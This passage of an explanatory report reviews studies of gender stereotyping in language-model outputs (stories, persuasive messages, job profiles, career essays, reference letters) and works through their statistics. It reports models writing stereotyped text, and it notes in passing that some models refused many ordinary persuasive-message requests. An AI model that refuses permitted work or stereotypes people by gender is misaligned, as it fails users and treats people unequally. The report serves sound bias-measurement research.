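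The changes in agency and communion combine into an alignment score of 0.151, which means sons' stories had about 16 percent more agentic words per communal word. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, produced too few usable stories to analyze separately. The other 15 models all had positive scores, and 14 of these stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was Mistral 7B, whose score of 0.025 could easily be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, 0.402, or about 49 percent more agentic words per communal word in stories for sons.

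The average effect on a single story is tiny, so a parent who compared two stories would learn almost nothing about it. At these rates, a 150-word story contains an average of about 4.8 agentic words when written for a daughter and 5.2 when written for a son. If the words occurred at random at those rates, the son's story would have more of them in about 49 percent of pairs and the daughter's in about 39 percent, with ties in the rest.

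The effect is small, but the large sample makes the estimate precise. Chance differences between stories cancel out as the number of stories grows, while a consistent difference remains. With more than 30,000 stories for each gender, the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in agentic words runs only from 7.8 to 9.3 percent.

In a small test with 50 stories per gender, there is about a one-in-five chance of finding *more* agentic words in the daughters' stories. A tester would need about 470 stories per gender for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. These figures assume the same random model. Real stories probably vary more, so the number needed is probably higher. GPT-4.1's results also varied in direction. Its alignment score was positive in each of five runs, with up to 420 stories per gender, but agentic words alone were slightly more common for sons in some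 runs and for daughters in others.

On average, agentic words were more common for sons, and communal words less common, with all 12 narrators and all 35 countries that the researchers used in the prompts. The increase in agentic words ranged from 0.4 percent when the family came from the Philippines to 16 percent when it came from Iran, and some models reversed the pattern for some countries. Sociable words were 22 percent less frequent for sons when a father narrated, but only 9 percent less frequent when a grandmother did. Someone who tests only one narrator and one country could therefore badly misjudge the size of the difference, even if they find the right direction.

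Over a year of nightly 150-word stories like these, a son would hear about 150 more agentic words than a daughter and about 180 fewer communal ones, out of roughly 55,000 words. Nobody has tested whether a difference of that size affects children, and the researchers do not claim that it does.

The numbers have other limits. The child who hears the story may not share the hero's gender, and the agency figures are less reliable than the communion figures because the agency dictionary's results matched human readers' judgments only weakly. The study measures stories against parity between sons and daughters, so it shows that models fall short of equal treatment, but not whether they do worse than parents. *Once Upon a Bias* cites earlier research that found gender differences in traditional fairy tales, so stories that parents invent may well show a gap too.

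### Persuasive messages to men and women

Models make a similar distinction when they write to adults. In a study published in January 2026, Pauli and colleagues used 150 requests for persuasive messages and 150 for political arguments, all drafted by GPT-4.1, and made a female and a male version of each. One pair, for example, was for a message persuading "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. The researchers sent the message requests to 13 models.

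GPT-4o then compared the two answers on 19 features of persuasive language, such as directness, politeness and appeals to emotion, with scores from −3 to +3. It scored each pair twice, in opposite orders, to cancel out any preference for the text that came first. In every model, the differences followed the stereotype. Messages to women were more affectionate, polite, communal and emotional, while those to men were more direct and agentic and relied more on logic. The political arguments showed the same pattern in the ten models analysed. The researchers excluded GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 because they refused so many of these requests.

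GPT Astra-6 matched human readers poorly on the bedtime stories, so a language-model judge needs checking. Pauli and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of human annotators on answers from one model, Llama 3.3. The annotators also tended to find the messages to women warmer and the messages to men more assertive. A second judge from a different company, Qwen2.5, ranked the 19 differences much as GPT-4o had (correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments). When the researchers replaced words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones, the ranking barely changed, so it did not simply depend on those words. These checks support the average pattern, which is easier to get right than the score of a particular pair.

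The researchers also had GPT-5 mini, but no other model, answer the English requests in 15 more languages, and it mostly drew the same distinctions. The size of the gap in each language was unrelated to how unequal men and women are in countries where people speak it.

To compare models, Pauli and colleagues add up the sizes of the 19 average differences, ignoring their directions. Chance differences therefore can't cancel out, and even a model that treated men and women alike would score above zero. The total is still useful for comparing models on the same requests. On messages, GPT-5 had a significantly larger total than the older GPT-4.1.

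The request contains no information about this coworker except her gender, so the model can adapt the message to her only by applying a general belief about women. Even if women on average preferred warmer messages, she might prefer a direct one, and the man in the other version might prefer a warm one. *Once Upon a Bias* proposes a reasonable test for such cases: when the prompt leaves someone's interests and preferences open, changing that person's gender should not systematically narrow what the model offers.

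Human writers may do the same thing, but the study has no human-written messages for comparison, and whether people do it as often is an open question. Pauli and colleagues point out that the differences match research on how women and men learn to speak. But that research is mostly about speakers, while the models used a style stereotypically associated with women speakers when writing to women. The wording of the requests may also matter, because few people would write "my female coworker" when they could give her name.

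### Animals with no stated gender

When a prompt leaves gender open, the first thing to measure is the gender of the characters that models write. Finkley and colleagues chose talking animals because the animal's gender is ambiguous and because human authors are known to favour male animals. The models continued a line in which one of seven animals says it must go to one of four places (a farm, a kitchen, a river or a store) and then arrives. A program identified the pronouns used for the animal in each story.

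Only 2.2 percent of the 23,800 stories had a feminine animal, but the models differed widely in how often they avoided gender. The table's last column, calculated from the others, excludes the gender-neutral stories.

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
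| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Human respondents | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

More than half of the feminine animals were cats, including all nine of Mistral's. Of 3,400 stories about bears, 8 had a feminine bear. Claude was the only model that made every kind of animal feminine at least once. The destination and the temperature made little difference.

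Finkley and colleagues say that the models were six times less likely than people to imagine a feminine animal. However, people completed only the river version of the line, and the models' share of feminine animals was slightly higher on that version than overall, at 2.8 percent. The like-for-like ratio is therefore closer to five. On the river version, the models also made the animal masculine less often than people did, in 31.6 percent of stories against about 40 percent, but the proportional gap was much larger for feminine animals.

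The researchers conclude that "neutrality bites". They argue that when a model avoids gender, female characters almost vanish from its stories while male ones remain, even though the model may look fair. Readers then rarely see a female hero, which matters to girls and to anyone who learns about the world from stories. The neutral wording also does little for non-binary people, since it consists almost entirely of "it" and the animal's name. Only two stories used "they" for a single animal. The researchers would prefer models to distribute genders more evenly among their characters.

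On the river version, neutral wording accounts for a little less than half of the shortfall in feminine animals. The models left the animal without a gender in 65.6 percent of stories, and people did so in 46.7 percent. If the extra neutral stories had replaced masculine and feminine animals in proportion, the feminine share would have fallen from 13.4 percent in people's stories to about 8.6 percent in the models', but it fell to 2.8 percent. The rest of the shortfall arises because, when the models did give the animal a gender, they used "he" more often than people did.

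The differences between models also count against the idea that neutrality causes the problem. OLMo 3 was the most neutral and had the second-highest share of feminine animals, while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had one of the lowest. In these six models, less neutral wording mostly meant more masculine animals. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a high rate of neutral wording can hide a severe skew among gendered characters. Testers should therefore report both the rate of neutral wording and the skew.

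Finkley and colleagues suggest that the models avoid gender so often because developers may use neutrality as a guardrail against known bias, but they present this as speculation and offer no evidence from a developer. It also seems to conflict with their reason for studying animals, which was that developers had probably not tuned their models for such stories. Both could be true if a tendency that models learned for people spread to animals. But "it" is also a normal English pronoun for an animal, and nearly half of the human respondents avoided gender too.

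### Occupations with more women than expected

Prompts about jobs often produce the opposite skew, toward women. In the stories that Chen and colleagues collected, women made up more than 80 percent of the characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, and men did so in 5. In a 2024 study that Finkley and colleagues discuss, Laura Spillner found that ChatGPT's stories overrepresented women both in jobs that women dominate and in some that men dominate.

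*Generating the Modal Worker* covers more than 1.5 million fictional workers in 41 occupations. The researchers asked four models for profiles of workers, such as an engineer in the United States, and repeated each request up to 10,000 times. The models rarely produced a mix of genders within an occupation. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium gave every worker the same gender, and GPT-4 did so for 99 percent of workers. For Gemini 2.5, the figure was 89 percent.

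This is partly how a model can exaggerate an existing stereotype. In the generated profiles, a job in which 70 percent of workers are women becomes one that only women do. Truck drivers, electricians and construction workers were also male even more often in the profiles than in the workforce.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, most of the generated workers had the gender that is the minority in the real job. In 20 of those 27, the models generated mostly women for a job held mostly by men. Women are 23 percent of American chefs, but all four models produced mostly female chefs. Women were 85 percent of the software developers and 78 percent of the engineers that Gemini generated, compared with real shares of 20 and 15 percent.

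Whether models over-represent women depends heavily on which occupations and models a tester includes and how the tester averages them. The audit's simple average across occupations shows a modest excess of women, but its pooled regression puts women 6.1 percentage points below their real share in an occupation with a middling gender balance. In separate regressions, women came out 7 to 11 points above their real share for GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek, and nearly 8 points below it for Gemini, despite the female engineers it wrote.

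The reversals look like the result of developers trying to counter the stereotype of male doctors and engineers. The audit suggests this about Gemini, but the Google statement it cites is about image generation. For text, the main evidence is that the outputs changed between older and newer models.

### Different descriptions of the women who appear

Models can write about a better balance of women and men without describing them in a more balanced way. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) examined both in the same texts in *More of the Same*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B for biographies and personas of people in 63 occupations without mentioning gender, then used pronouns and titles to sort the results by gender. On average, women outnumbered men, even across the occupations that men dominate in reality. Plumbers, carpenters and some other manual workers were still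 male. GPT-3.5 and Llama produced no non-binary people.

The researchers next looked for words that were significantly more common for one gender within the same occupation. Comparing within an occupation matters because "patients" would otherwise look like a feminine word if more of the women were nurses. To check whether these words followed the usual stereotypes, they also asked the same models explicitly for women and for men in each job and used the responses as a reference.

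Call the words that mark the explicitly requested women *W*, and those that mark the explicitly requested men *M*. Let *S* be the words that mark one gender in the gender-open texts. Each word has an embedding, and the cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 when they point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. For every word in *S*, the researchers found the nearest word in *W* and averaged these distances, then did the same with *M*:

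score = average distance from *S* to *W* − average distance from *S* to *M*

Suppose the gender-open texts about women have two marked words, "nurturing" and "empathetic". Their nearest neighbours in *W* are 0.1 and 0.2 away, and their nearest neighbours in *M* are 0.5 and 0.6 away. The average distances are 0.15 and 0.55, so the score is 0.15 − 0.55 = −0.40. A negative score means the words are closer to those for explicitly requested women than to those for men, and a positive score means the opposite.

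In all three models, the scores for women and men differed significantly and in the expected direction. When a model made an engineer a woman without being asked to, it described her much as it would have if the user had asked for a woman. Leaving gender out of the request therefore does not avoid the differences found with matched prompts.

The score shows that the descriptions differ, but a difference could be as harmless as "husband" and "wife", so Mickel and colleagues also examined the words themselves. In the first version of the paper, they grouped the words by hand. Words about care, empathy, nurturing and appearance mostly marked women. Some sports words marked only men and the rest only women. But words about family marked men more often than women, the reverse of the old stereotype. For the published version, they used a program to group words with similar meanings, and again found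 groups, such as one with "compassionate" and "empathetic", that leaned strongly towards women.

These results leave out the jobs with the most lopsided gender split. The comparison needs texts about both genders, so the researchers dropped any occupation in which either gender made up less than 10 percent of a model's characters. The audit of fictional workers suggests that this could become a serious limit with newer models, since there are no male nurses to compare if a model writes only female ones. Testers have to go back to matched prompts for such jobs.

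Mickel and colleagues also warn that adding women can increase the amount of stereotyped text. For example, a hypothetical model might call 30 percent of its female characters and 10 percent of its male characters compassionate. Raising the number of women from 40 to 80 in every 100 characters would double the number of compassionate women from 12 to 24, even though the model describes women this way at the same rate. Someone who counted only the women would record an improvement.

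In this study, the gap in description widened from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o mini. The newer model wrote about more women, and on average its words for women and men were also closer to those it used when a user specified the gender.

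## Testing a neutral system prompt on career essays

Developers who find a gender gap in a model's default output usually try a system prompt first. Hossain and colleagues tested two system prompts on career essays to prepare for an experiment in which students wrote with the model's help. They needed one assistant that stereotyped and one that did not, so they first had the model write essays alone under each prompt. Under the neutral prompt, the model described men and women in nearly the same way, but the study can't show that the prompt was the reason.

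### Four graduates and two prompts

The researchers wrote four short biographies of recent graduates, each with two agentic and two communal experiences. One graduate builds a working circuit prototype, starts a photography business, helps flood-affected communities and counsels new students. Each biography has a male and a female version that differ only in name and pronouns. To check that the biographies were balanced, the researchers ran them through Wan and Chang's agency classifier and asked social scientists to review them.

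Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, at a temperature of 1.0, then wrote career-plan essays of at least 200 words. In each essay, the model had to choose a career for the graduate and discuss the graduate's strengths, preferred work style and likely challenges. Combining each of the four biographies with 100 common American names for each gender produced 800 essays per prompt, or 1,600 in all.

Both prompts instruct the model to use a warm tone and answer concisely, and limit their special instructions to career topics. The neutral prompt adds the fairness instruction against bias and stereotypical jobs, and tells the model to base its suggestions only on the person's experiences, skills and interests. The biased prompt describes men as "naturally driven, ambitious, and suited to leadership" and women as "naturally warm, supportive, and suited to collaborative roles". It tells the model to suggest stereotyped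 jobs for each and to deny any bias.

### Agency scores under each prompt

The table gives the mean agency scores.

| System prompt | Essays about men | Essays about women | Agency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 (p = .105) |
| Biased | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 (p < .001) |
| Difference | +0.021 | −0.303 | +0.324 |

In a 12-sentence essay, the neutral gap would be about a quarter of a sentence and the biased gap about four sentences.

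The biased prompt makes claims about both genders, but it mainly changed the essays about women. Their average score was about half what it was under the neutral prompt, while the average for essays about men was only slightly higher (p = .086). The drop in women's scores accounts for 94 percent of the difference between the gender gaps under the two prompts. A tester who reported only the gap would miss this and might try to fix the problem by toning down the essays about men.

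Part of the fall probably came from the choice of job. Under the biased prompt, 93.5 percent of the essays about women recommended a female-dominated occupation, and a plan for a future social worker will mention care whether it describes a man or a woman. Comparing essays that recommend the same job would separate the effect of job choice from other changes in the wording, but that would be hard with these essays. The only jobs the biased model recommended to both men and women had a fairly even gender balance, and only 26 of the 400 women received one.

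### What a non-significant gap means

The p-value of .105 means that if the true gap were zero, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance in about 10.5 percent of such experiments. The gap is not significant by the usual 5 percent standard. Hossain and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the neutral prompt does not induce gender-differentiated language, although they refer to a "residual agency gap" in an appendix.

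A confidence interval shows which true gaps are compatible with the data. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the essays' scores spread around their mean, was 0.161 for men and 0.168 for women. With 400 essays each:

standard error = √(0.161²/400 + 0.168²/400) ≈ 0.0116

95% interval = 0.019 ± 1.96 × 0.0116 ≈ −0.004 to 0.042

The data are therefore compatible with no gap, a very small gap in women's favour, or a gap of 0.042 in men's favour, which is close to the 0.047 gap in the ChatGPT reference letters. If the gap stayed at 0.019, about 580 essays per gender would be enough to make it statistically significant.

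Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a high p-value can't establish that an effect is absent, because the calculation starts by assuming there is no effect and can only count against that assumption. Halsey cites an estimate that about half of scientific papers make the mistake of reporting non-significant results as showing no effect.

An equivalence test checks whether a gap is too small to matter. The tester chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter in practice. One test checks whether the data rule out a gap at or above the margin, and another checks whether they rule out an equally large gap in the opposite direction. If the data rule out both, the tester can conclude that the true gap is smaller than the margin. The same conclusion follows when the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin in both directions. The interval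 is 90 percent because each test allows a 5 percent error rate on its own side.

Here the 90 percent interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.038. The table shows the results of an equivalence test at several margins, assuming the essays are independent. Each p-value is the larger of the two from the one-sided tests.

| Margin | p-value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | .47 | Undecided |
| 0.03 | .17 | Undecided |
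| 0.04 | .04 | Gap smaller than the margin |
| 0.05 | .004 | Gap smaller than the margin |

The margin decides the result, so a tester has to choose it before seeing the data. Hossain and colleagues did not set one, and anyone who chose 0.04 now would know that it passes. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, avoids this problem by reporting the tightest margin that the data support and leaving readers to judge whether it is tight enough. For these essays, that margin would be 0.038. A tester could also derive the margin from how much a set of comparison models differ from one another, as *Relative Bias* (2025) does for its own bias scores.

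Establishing equivalence within a smaller margin requires more essays. Lakens (2017) calculates in *Equivalence Tests* that a margin of 0.2 standard deviations requires 429 observations per group for an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence when the true difference is zero. Halving the margin raises the requirement to 1,713. For these essays, the two margins are about 0.033 and 0.016 on the agency scale, so 400 essays per gender could not reliably have established equivalence within a margin much smaller than 0.033.

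A gap can also be statistically significant and still be smaller than the margin. With 3,000 essays per gender and the same gap of 0.019, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.011 to 0.027. The model would clearly treat men and women differently, but a tester who had set a margin of 0.03 could call the difference too small to matter.

All these figures are for the gap that the classifier measures. If the classifier were only 75 percent accurate on career essays, the measured gap would be half the true gap, and the 95 percent interval for the true gap would run from −0.008 to 0.084.

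### Eight hundred essays about four people

The calculations above treat every essay as a separate piece of evidence, but whether that is right depends on the question. Repeated answers to one prompt may be independent draws from what a model writes for that prompt, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out, but they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. The 400 essays per gender are plenty for measuring how Llama writes about these four graduates, but they amount to a sample of only four graduates for measuring how it writes about graduates in general.

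The matched design removes part of the problem. If the model writes more agentic essays about the circuit builder than about the badminton player, it does so for both genders, and the difference cancels out of the gender gap. Matching doesn't remove variation in the gap itself. The model might treat male and female circuit builders differently but male and female badminton players alike, and four biographies give little evidence of how common either case is.

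A standard formula gives the cost. When observations come in groups of *n*, and *ρ* is the correlation between observations in the same group, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)

Suppose a tester pairs each essay about a man with one about a woman for the same biography, which gives 100 differences per biography. If the differences within a biography have a correlation of only 0.03, the design effect is 1 + 0.03 × 99, or about 4. The standard error doubles, and the 95 percent interval widens to roughly −0.026 to 0.064. The estimated gap is still 0.019, so a reader could not tell from the estimate alone that a tester had wrongly treated the differences as independent. In one part of its analysis, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used 5,200 scored texts from eight distinct prompts and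 their paraphrases, and took the number of distinct prompts as its sample size.

Software can adjust standard errors for grouping, but the usual adjustment is unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites a minimum of about 50 groups. With only four biographies, the simplest approach is to calculate one gap per biography and treat the four gaps as the data. If the gaps were 0.07, 0.03, 0.00 and −0.02, their average would be 0.02. With four values, the multiplier for a 95 percent interval is 3.18 instead of 1.96, so the interval would run from −0.04 to 0.08. The career-essay paper gives only pooled scores for the model's essays, so readers can't calculate the real interval this way.

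Researchers make the same mistake in brain imaging. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, most would hesitate to compare five people with five others, yet many routinely compare one small set of pictures or words with another.

In a much larger hiring study from November 2026, *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 public résumés and compared five models' responses to the versions of each one. They also repeated some requests unchanged to see how much the answers varied anyway. On average, every model estimated salaries about 1 to 3 percent higher for the male versions.

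However, Keita and colleagues' main comparison is less closely matched, because the male versions also contained adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones adjectives such as "empathetic". The salary gap therefore combines the effects of gender and wording. When they gave both versions of 300 résumés the same adjectives and phrases, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. A good test of career essays would use pairs as closely matched as Hossain's and many more biographies.

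### The stereotype congruence rate

The agency score measures how an essay describes someone, but not which job it recommends. To measure the recommendations, Hossain and colleagues introduce the stereotype congruence rate, the share of essays that recommend an occupation dominated by the subject's own gender. They use American labour statistics to classify each job as male-dominated if more than 60 percent of its workers are men, female-dominated if more than 60 percent are women, and neutral otherwise. This report calls the neutral jobs "balanced" to avoid confusion with the neutral prompt. Essays that recommend balanced jobs count in the total but never as matches.

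The rate of congruent recommendations was 0.351 under the neutral prompt and 0.740 under the biased one, or about 2.1 times as high. The paper says that congruent recommendations were "over five times more likely" under the biased prompt, but this is based on an odds ratio of 5.26.

The low rate under the neutral prompt looks like evidence of varied advice. The counts tell a different story.

| System prompt and subject | Male-dominated job | Female-dominated job | Balanced job |
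|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, men | 270 (67.5%) | 3 (0.8%) | 127 (31.8%) |
| Neutral, women | 270 (67.5%) | 11 (2.8%) | 119 (29.8%) |
| Biased, men | 218 (54.5%) | 0 | 182 (45.5%) |
| Biased, women | 0 | 374 (93.5%) | 26 (6.5%) |

With equal numbers of men and women, the congruence rate is the average of the share of men who got male-dominated jobs and the share of women who got female-dominated ones. Under the neutral prompt, these shares were 67.5 and 2.8 percent, giving a rate of about 35.1 percent. The rate is low because the model recommended male-dominated jobs to most people of both genders, and such a recommendation counts as a match only for a man.

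The rate therefore depends both on whether the model treats men and women differently and on how often it recommends balanced jobs. One way to separate these effects is to subtract the counter-stereotypical share (men with female-dominated jobs and women with male-dominated ones). The result is zero for any model that ignores gender. The first five rows below describe hypothetical models.

| Model | Congruence rate | Counter-stereotypical share | Difference |
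|---|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated jobs for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Female-dominated jobs for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Balanced jobs for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each gender gets the other's jobs | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Each gender gets its own jobs | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Llama, neutral prompt | 0.351 | 0.341 | 0.010 |
| Llama, biased prompt | 0.740 | 0 | 0.740 |

A model that ignores gender completely scores 0.50 if it recommends only male-dominated jobs and 0 if it recommends only balanced ones. A model that reverses every stereotype could also score 0. By the difference in the last column, Llama treated men and women almost alike under the neutral prompt. The remaining difference of 0.010 comes from 11 women and 3 men with female-dominated jobs, and could easily be chance.

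Equal treatment does not mean the advice was good. Hossain and colleagues interpret the 67.5 percent as a default that favours male-dominated, agentic careers for everybody. That may be right, since the biographies also mention tutoring and peer counselling, yet the model almost never suggested teaching or counselling as a career. But the biographies contain a circuit project, a hackathon win and two leadership posts. They balance agentic and communal experiences, but not necessarily the jobs those experiences lead to. Testing biographies that point towards nursing or primary teaching would show how much of the 67.5 percent comes from the model.

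The job labels also introduce errors. In the student experiment's list of occupations, "politician" counts as female-dominated because the researchers matched it to managers of social and community services, 73.9 percent of whom are women, so an essay that encouraged a woman to enter politics would count as stereotyped. Project managers, 43.7 percent of whom are women, count as balanced at the 60 percent threshold but male-dominated at the 55 percent threshold. Borderline jobs like this may be why men got male-dominated jobs less often under the biased prompt than under the neutral one, even though the biased prompt called for them.

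### No essays from the plain default

Llama's essays under the neutral prompt come close to parity between men and women. Two features of the study prevent a stronger conclusion.

The system prompt includes a fairness instruction, so the results are evidence about the instruction and the model together. The prompt also has instructions to rely on the person's experiences, which could reduce stereotyping by itself, and to be warm, which could make every essay more communal. The warmth instruction appears in both prompts, so it can't explain the difference between their results, but it could make the results from either prompt differ from the default.

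Second, the model wrote no essays without a system prompt. According to an appendix, the control condition used no system prompt, but the control group was students writing without AI. If Llama's default gap on this task is 0.10, the neutral prompt removed about four fifths of it. If the default gap is 0.019, the prompt changed nothing, and if it is zero, the prompt may have added a little. The effect of the biased prompt is uncertain for the same reason. Women's scores were much lower with it than with the neutral prompt, but part of that difference could be because the neutral prompt raised their scores.

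Results from other tasks suggest that Llama's default output is gendered. Pauli and colleagues found gender differences in its persuasive messages. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked Llama and three other models for salary advice for male and female candidates who were otherwise identical. Llama recommended a target $1,594 higher for men, the smallest gap of the four. The largest was $15,915, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These results make a gap in the default career essays plausible, but they don't show how large it would be, because a bias score on one kind of text poorly predicts the score on another.

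### The arms of a test that could show a reduction

An arm is one version of the experiment. The two essential arms are one with the full neutral prompt and one with no system prompt, both using the same biographies, names, model and settings. The other arms in the table help explain any reduction in stereotyping.

| Arm | System prompt | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Plain default | None | The baseline |
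| Placeholder | Tone, length and topic instructions, padded to the length of the full prompt | Shows whether any system prompt changes the gap |
| Mention of gender | The placeholder, with a remark that the graduates include men and women | Shows whether raising the subject is enough |
| Fairness instruction | The placeholder, with the sentence against bias and stereotypical jobs | Isolates that sentence |
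| Full neutral prompt | Hossain's wording | Tests the prompt that a developer would use |
| Biased prompt | Hossain's wording | Confirms that the scoring can detect a gap |

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a reminder meant to stop models from seeing false correlations with a placeholder, an unrelated reminder of about the same length. Both changed the model's internal activity, but only the first substantially increased activity linked to analytical and causal reasoning.

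The arm that only mentions gender matters because the mention alone can change what a model writes. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six models prompts about people with various physical attributes, with and without an explicit reference to gender. The prompts contained no fairness instruction, yet the reference shifted the models' pronouns, typically from "he" towards "they". Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of the model in the career study, shifted much less than the others, so mentioning gender may have little effect in that study.

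The measure of success is the default gap minus the gap under the neutral prompt, with a confidence interval for that difference. Testing each gap separately against zero can make the prompt look effective even when the data are consistent with no reduction. If the default gap were 0.047 and the neutral gap 0.019, with 400 essays per gender in each arm, only the default gap would differ significantly from zero. But the reduction of 0.028 would have a standard error of about 0.016 and a 95 percent interval from about −0.004 to 0.060, which includes zero.

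To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a reduction of 0.028, a tester would need about 1,080 essays per gender in each arm, assuming the essays were independent. Pairing 50 biographies with 22 names of each gender would provide enough, for a total of 13,200 essays across all six arms. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts, and using a pilot to estimate how much they vary. It also advises deciding in advance how to handle multiple comparisons, and six arms allow fifteen pairwise comparisons. If the pilot shows that the reduction differs widely between biographies, the tester should add biographies, because more essays about the same 50 graduates can't reduce the uncertainty from that variation.

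## Telling the model to avoid stereotypes

The easiest response to a gender gap is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to avoid bias. Hossain's neutral prompt contained such a sentence, but that study had no plain default prompt to compare it with. Wan and Chang made that comparison on other kinds of text, giving three models the same requests with and without a fairness instruction. The gender gap shrank in three cases and grew in six, and chance could explain nearly all of the changes.

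### The LABE benchmark and its human comparison

Wan and Chang used their own benchmark, Language Agency Bias Evaluation (LABE), which has 5,400 prompts: 2,400 for biographies, 2,400 for reference letters and 600 for reviews of professors. Each prompt fills in a template with a name, a gender, a race and either an age and occupation or an academic department. A typical prompt is a request for a detailed reference letter for Emily, a 30-year-old White female athlete. The prompts give the person's gender explicitly but no information about what the person has done, so the model has to invent the person's achievements and character.

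The three models were GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Wan and Chang scored the texts with their agency classifier and compared them with existing texts of the same kinds. The table shows their results converted to agency gaps.

| Kind of text | Comparison texts | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.051 (people) | 0.042 | 0.054 | 0.043 |
| Professor reviews | 0.009 (people) | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.058 |
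| Reference letters | 0.023 (models given detailed biographies) | 0.047 | 0.054 | 0.047 |

Wan and Chang conclude that models are often more gender-biased than people. For biographies, this is true only of Mistral, whose gap was 0.004 larger than the human one, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 had smaller gaps than the human writers. The human biographies cover real people in 28 professions, including pastors and surgeons, but the models wrote about invented people in 12 occupations, such as podcaster and dancer. Some of the human gap could reflect real differences between careers.

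The models did much worse than people on professor reviews, but the human figure is uncertain. Only 447 of about 2,500 human reviews were about women, and the gap ranged from 0.22 in accounting to −0.10 in fine arts. The classifier's accuracy on student reviews is also unknown.

LABE gives fair evidence that language models show more gender stereotyping than human writers in reviews, but little evidence that they do in biographies. It gives no evidence for letters, because the comparison letters were also written by a model.

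### A fairness instruction on the same prompts

Wan and Chang tested the instruction on 96 randomly chosen prompts for each kind of text. They ran each prompt unchanged, then again with a final sentence telling the model to "ensure that you display no biases in language agency across gender or race". They report the variance between men and women, which grows with the square of the agency gap. The last two columns convert this variance to the approximate size of the gap, ignoring its direction.

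| Model and text | Variance, plain | Variance, instructed | Gap, plain | Gap, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, biographies | 21.93 | 29.55 | 0.033 | 0.038 |
| GPT-3.5, reviews | 6.35 | 15.50 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| GPT-3.5, letters | 40.99 | 3.15 | 0.045 | 0.013 |
| Mistral, biographies | 45.08 | 29.22 | 0.047 | 0.038 |
| Mistral, reviews | 0.05 | 103.77 | 0.002 | 0.072 |
| Mistral, letters | 38.76 | 89.50 | 0.044 | 0.067 |
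| Llama 3, biographies | 14.28 | 60.12 | 0.027 | 0.055 |
| Llama 3, reviews | 16.26 | 2.85 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| Llama 3, letters | 21.60 | 27.58 | 0.033 | 0.037 |

The largest relative changes in variance were a 92 percent fall in GPT-3.5's letters and a roughly two-thousandfold rise in Mistral's reviews, but the agency gap fell by only about 0.03 in the first case and rose by only about 0.07 in the second. Wan and Chang conclude that prompting is unstable and often makes bias worse, and they instead rewrite communal sentences after the model has produced them.

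The results support the description "unstable", but not "worse". If the instruction had no effect and each of the nine cases were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about half the time. When Wan and Chang averaged the variances for gender, for race and for the two combined, the average was lower with the instruction in five cases and higher in four.

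The samples are also small. The 96 prompts cover about 48 men and 48 women, so three runs produce about 144 texts per gender. If the scores vary as much as they did in Hossain's career essays, the change between the two conditions could be as large as 0.054 in either direction by chance. Only the change in Mistral's reviews is larger. With nine comparisons, there would be roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one change as large as Mistral's even if the instruction had no effect.

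With no instruction, Mistral's reviews had an agency gap of 0.041 on the full set of 600 prompts but 0.002 on the 96 sampled prompts, so the near-zero starting point was probably due to chance. All nine variances measured without an instruction were lower in the sample than on the full benchmark. Simply running the prompts again might have raised some of them.

If the full benchmark is the baseline without the instruction, the count reverses, with lower variance under the instruction in six cases and higher variance in three. This comparison can't show that the instruction works, because it is less closely matched, with 96 prompts set against a much larger collection. But since the result depends on the choice of sample, it is a weak basis for advising for or against fairness instructions.

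### Overshooting and old models

An instruction can also reverse the gap between men and women. On the full benchmark, GPT-3.5's reviews were more agentic for men by 0.033 without the instruction, and more agentic for women by 0.026 with it. This was the only reversal in the nine cases, and the variance doesn't show it.

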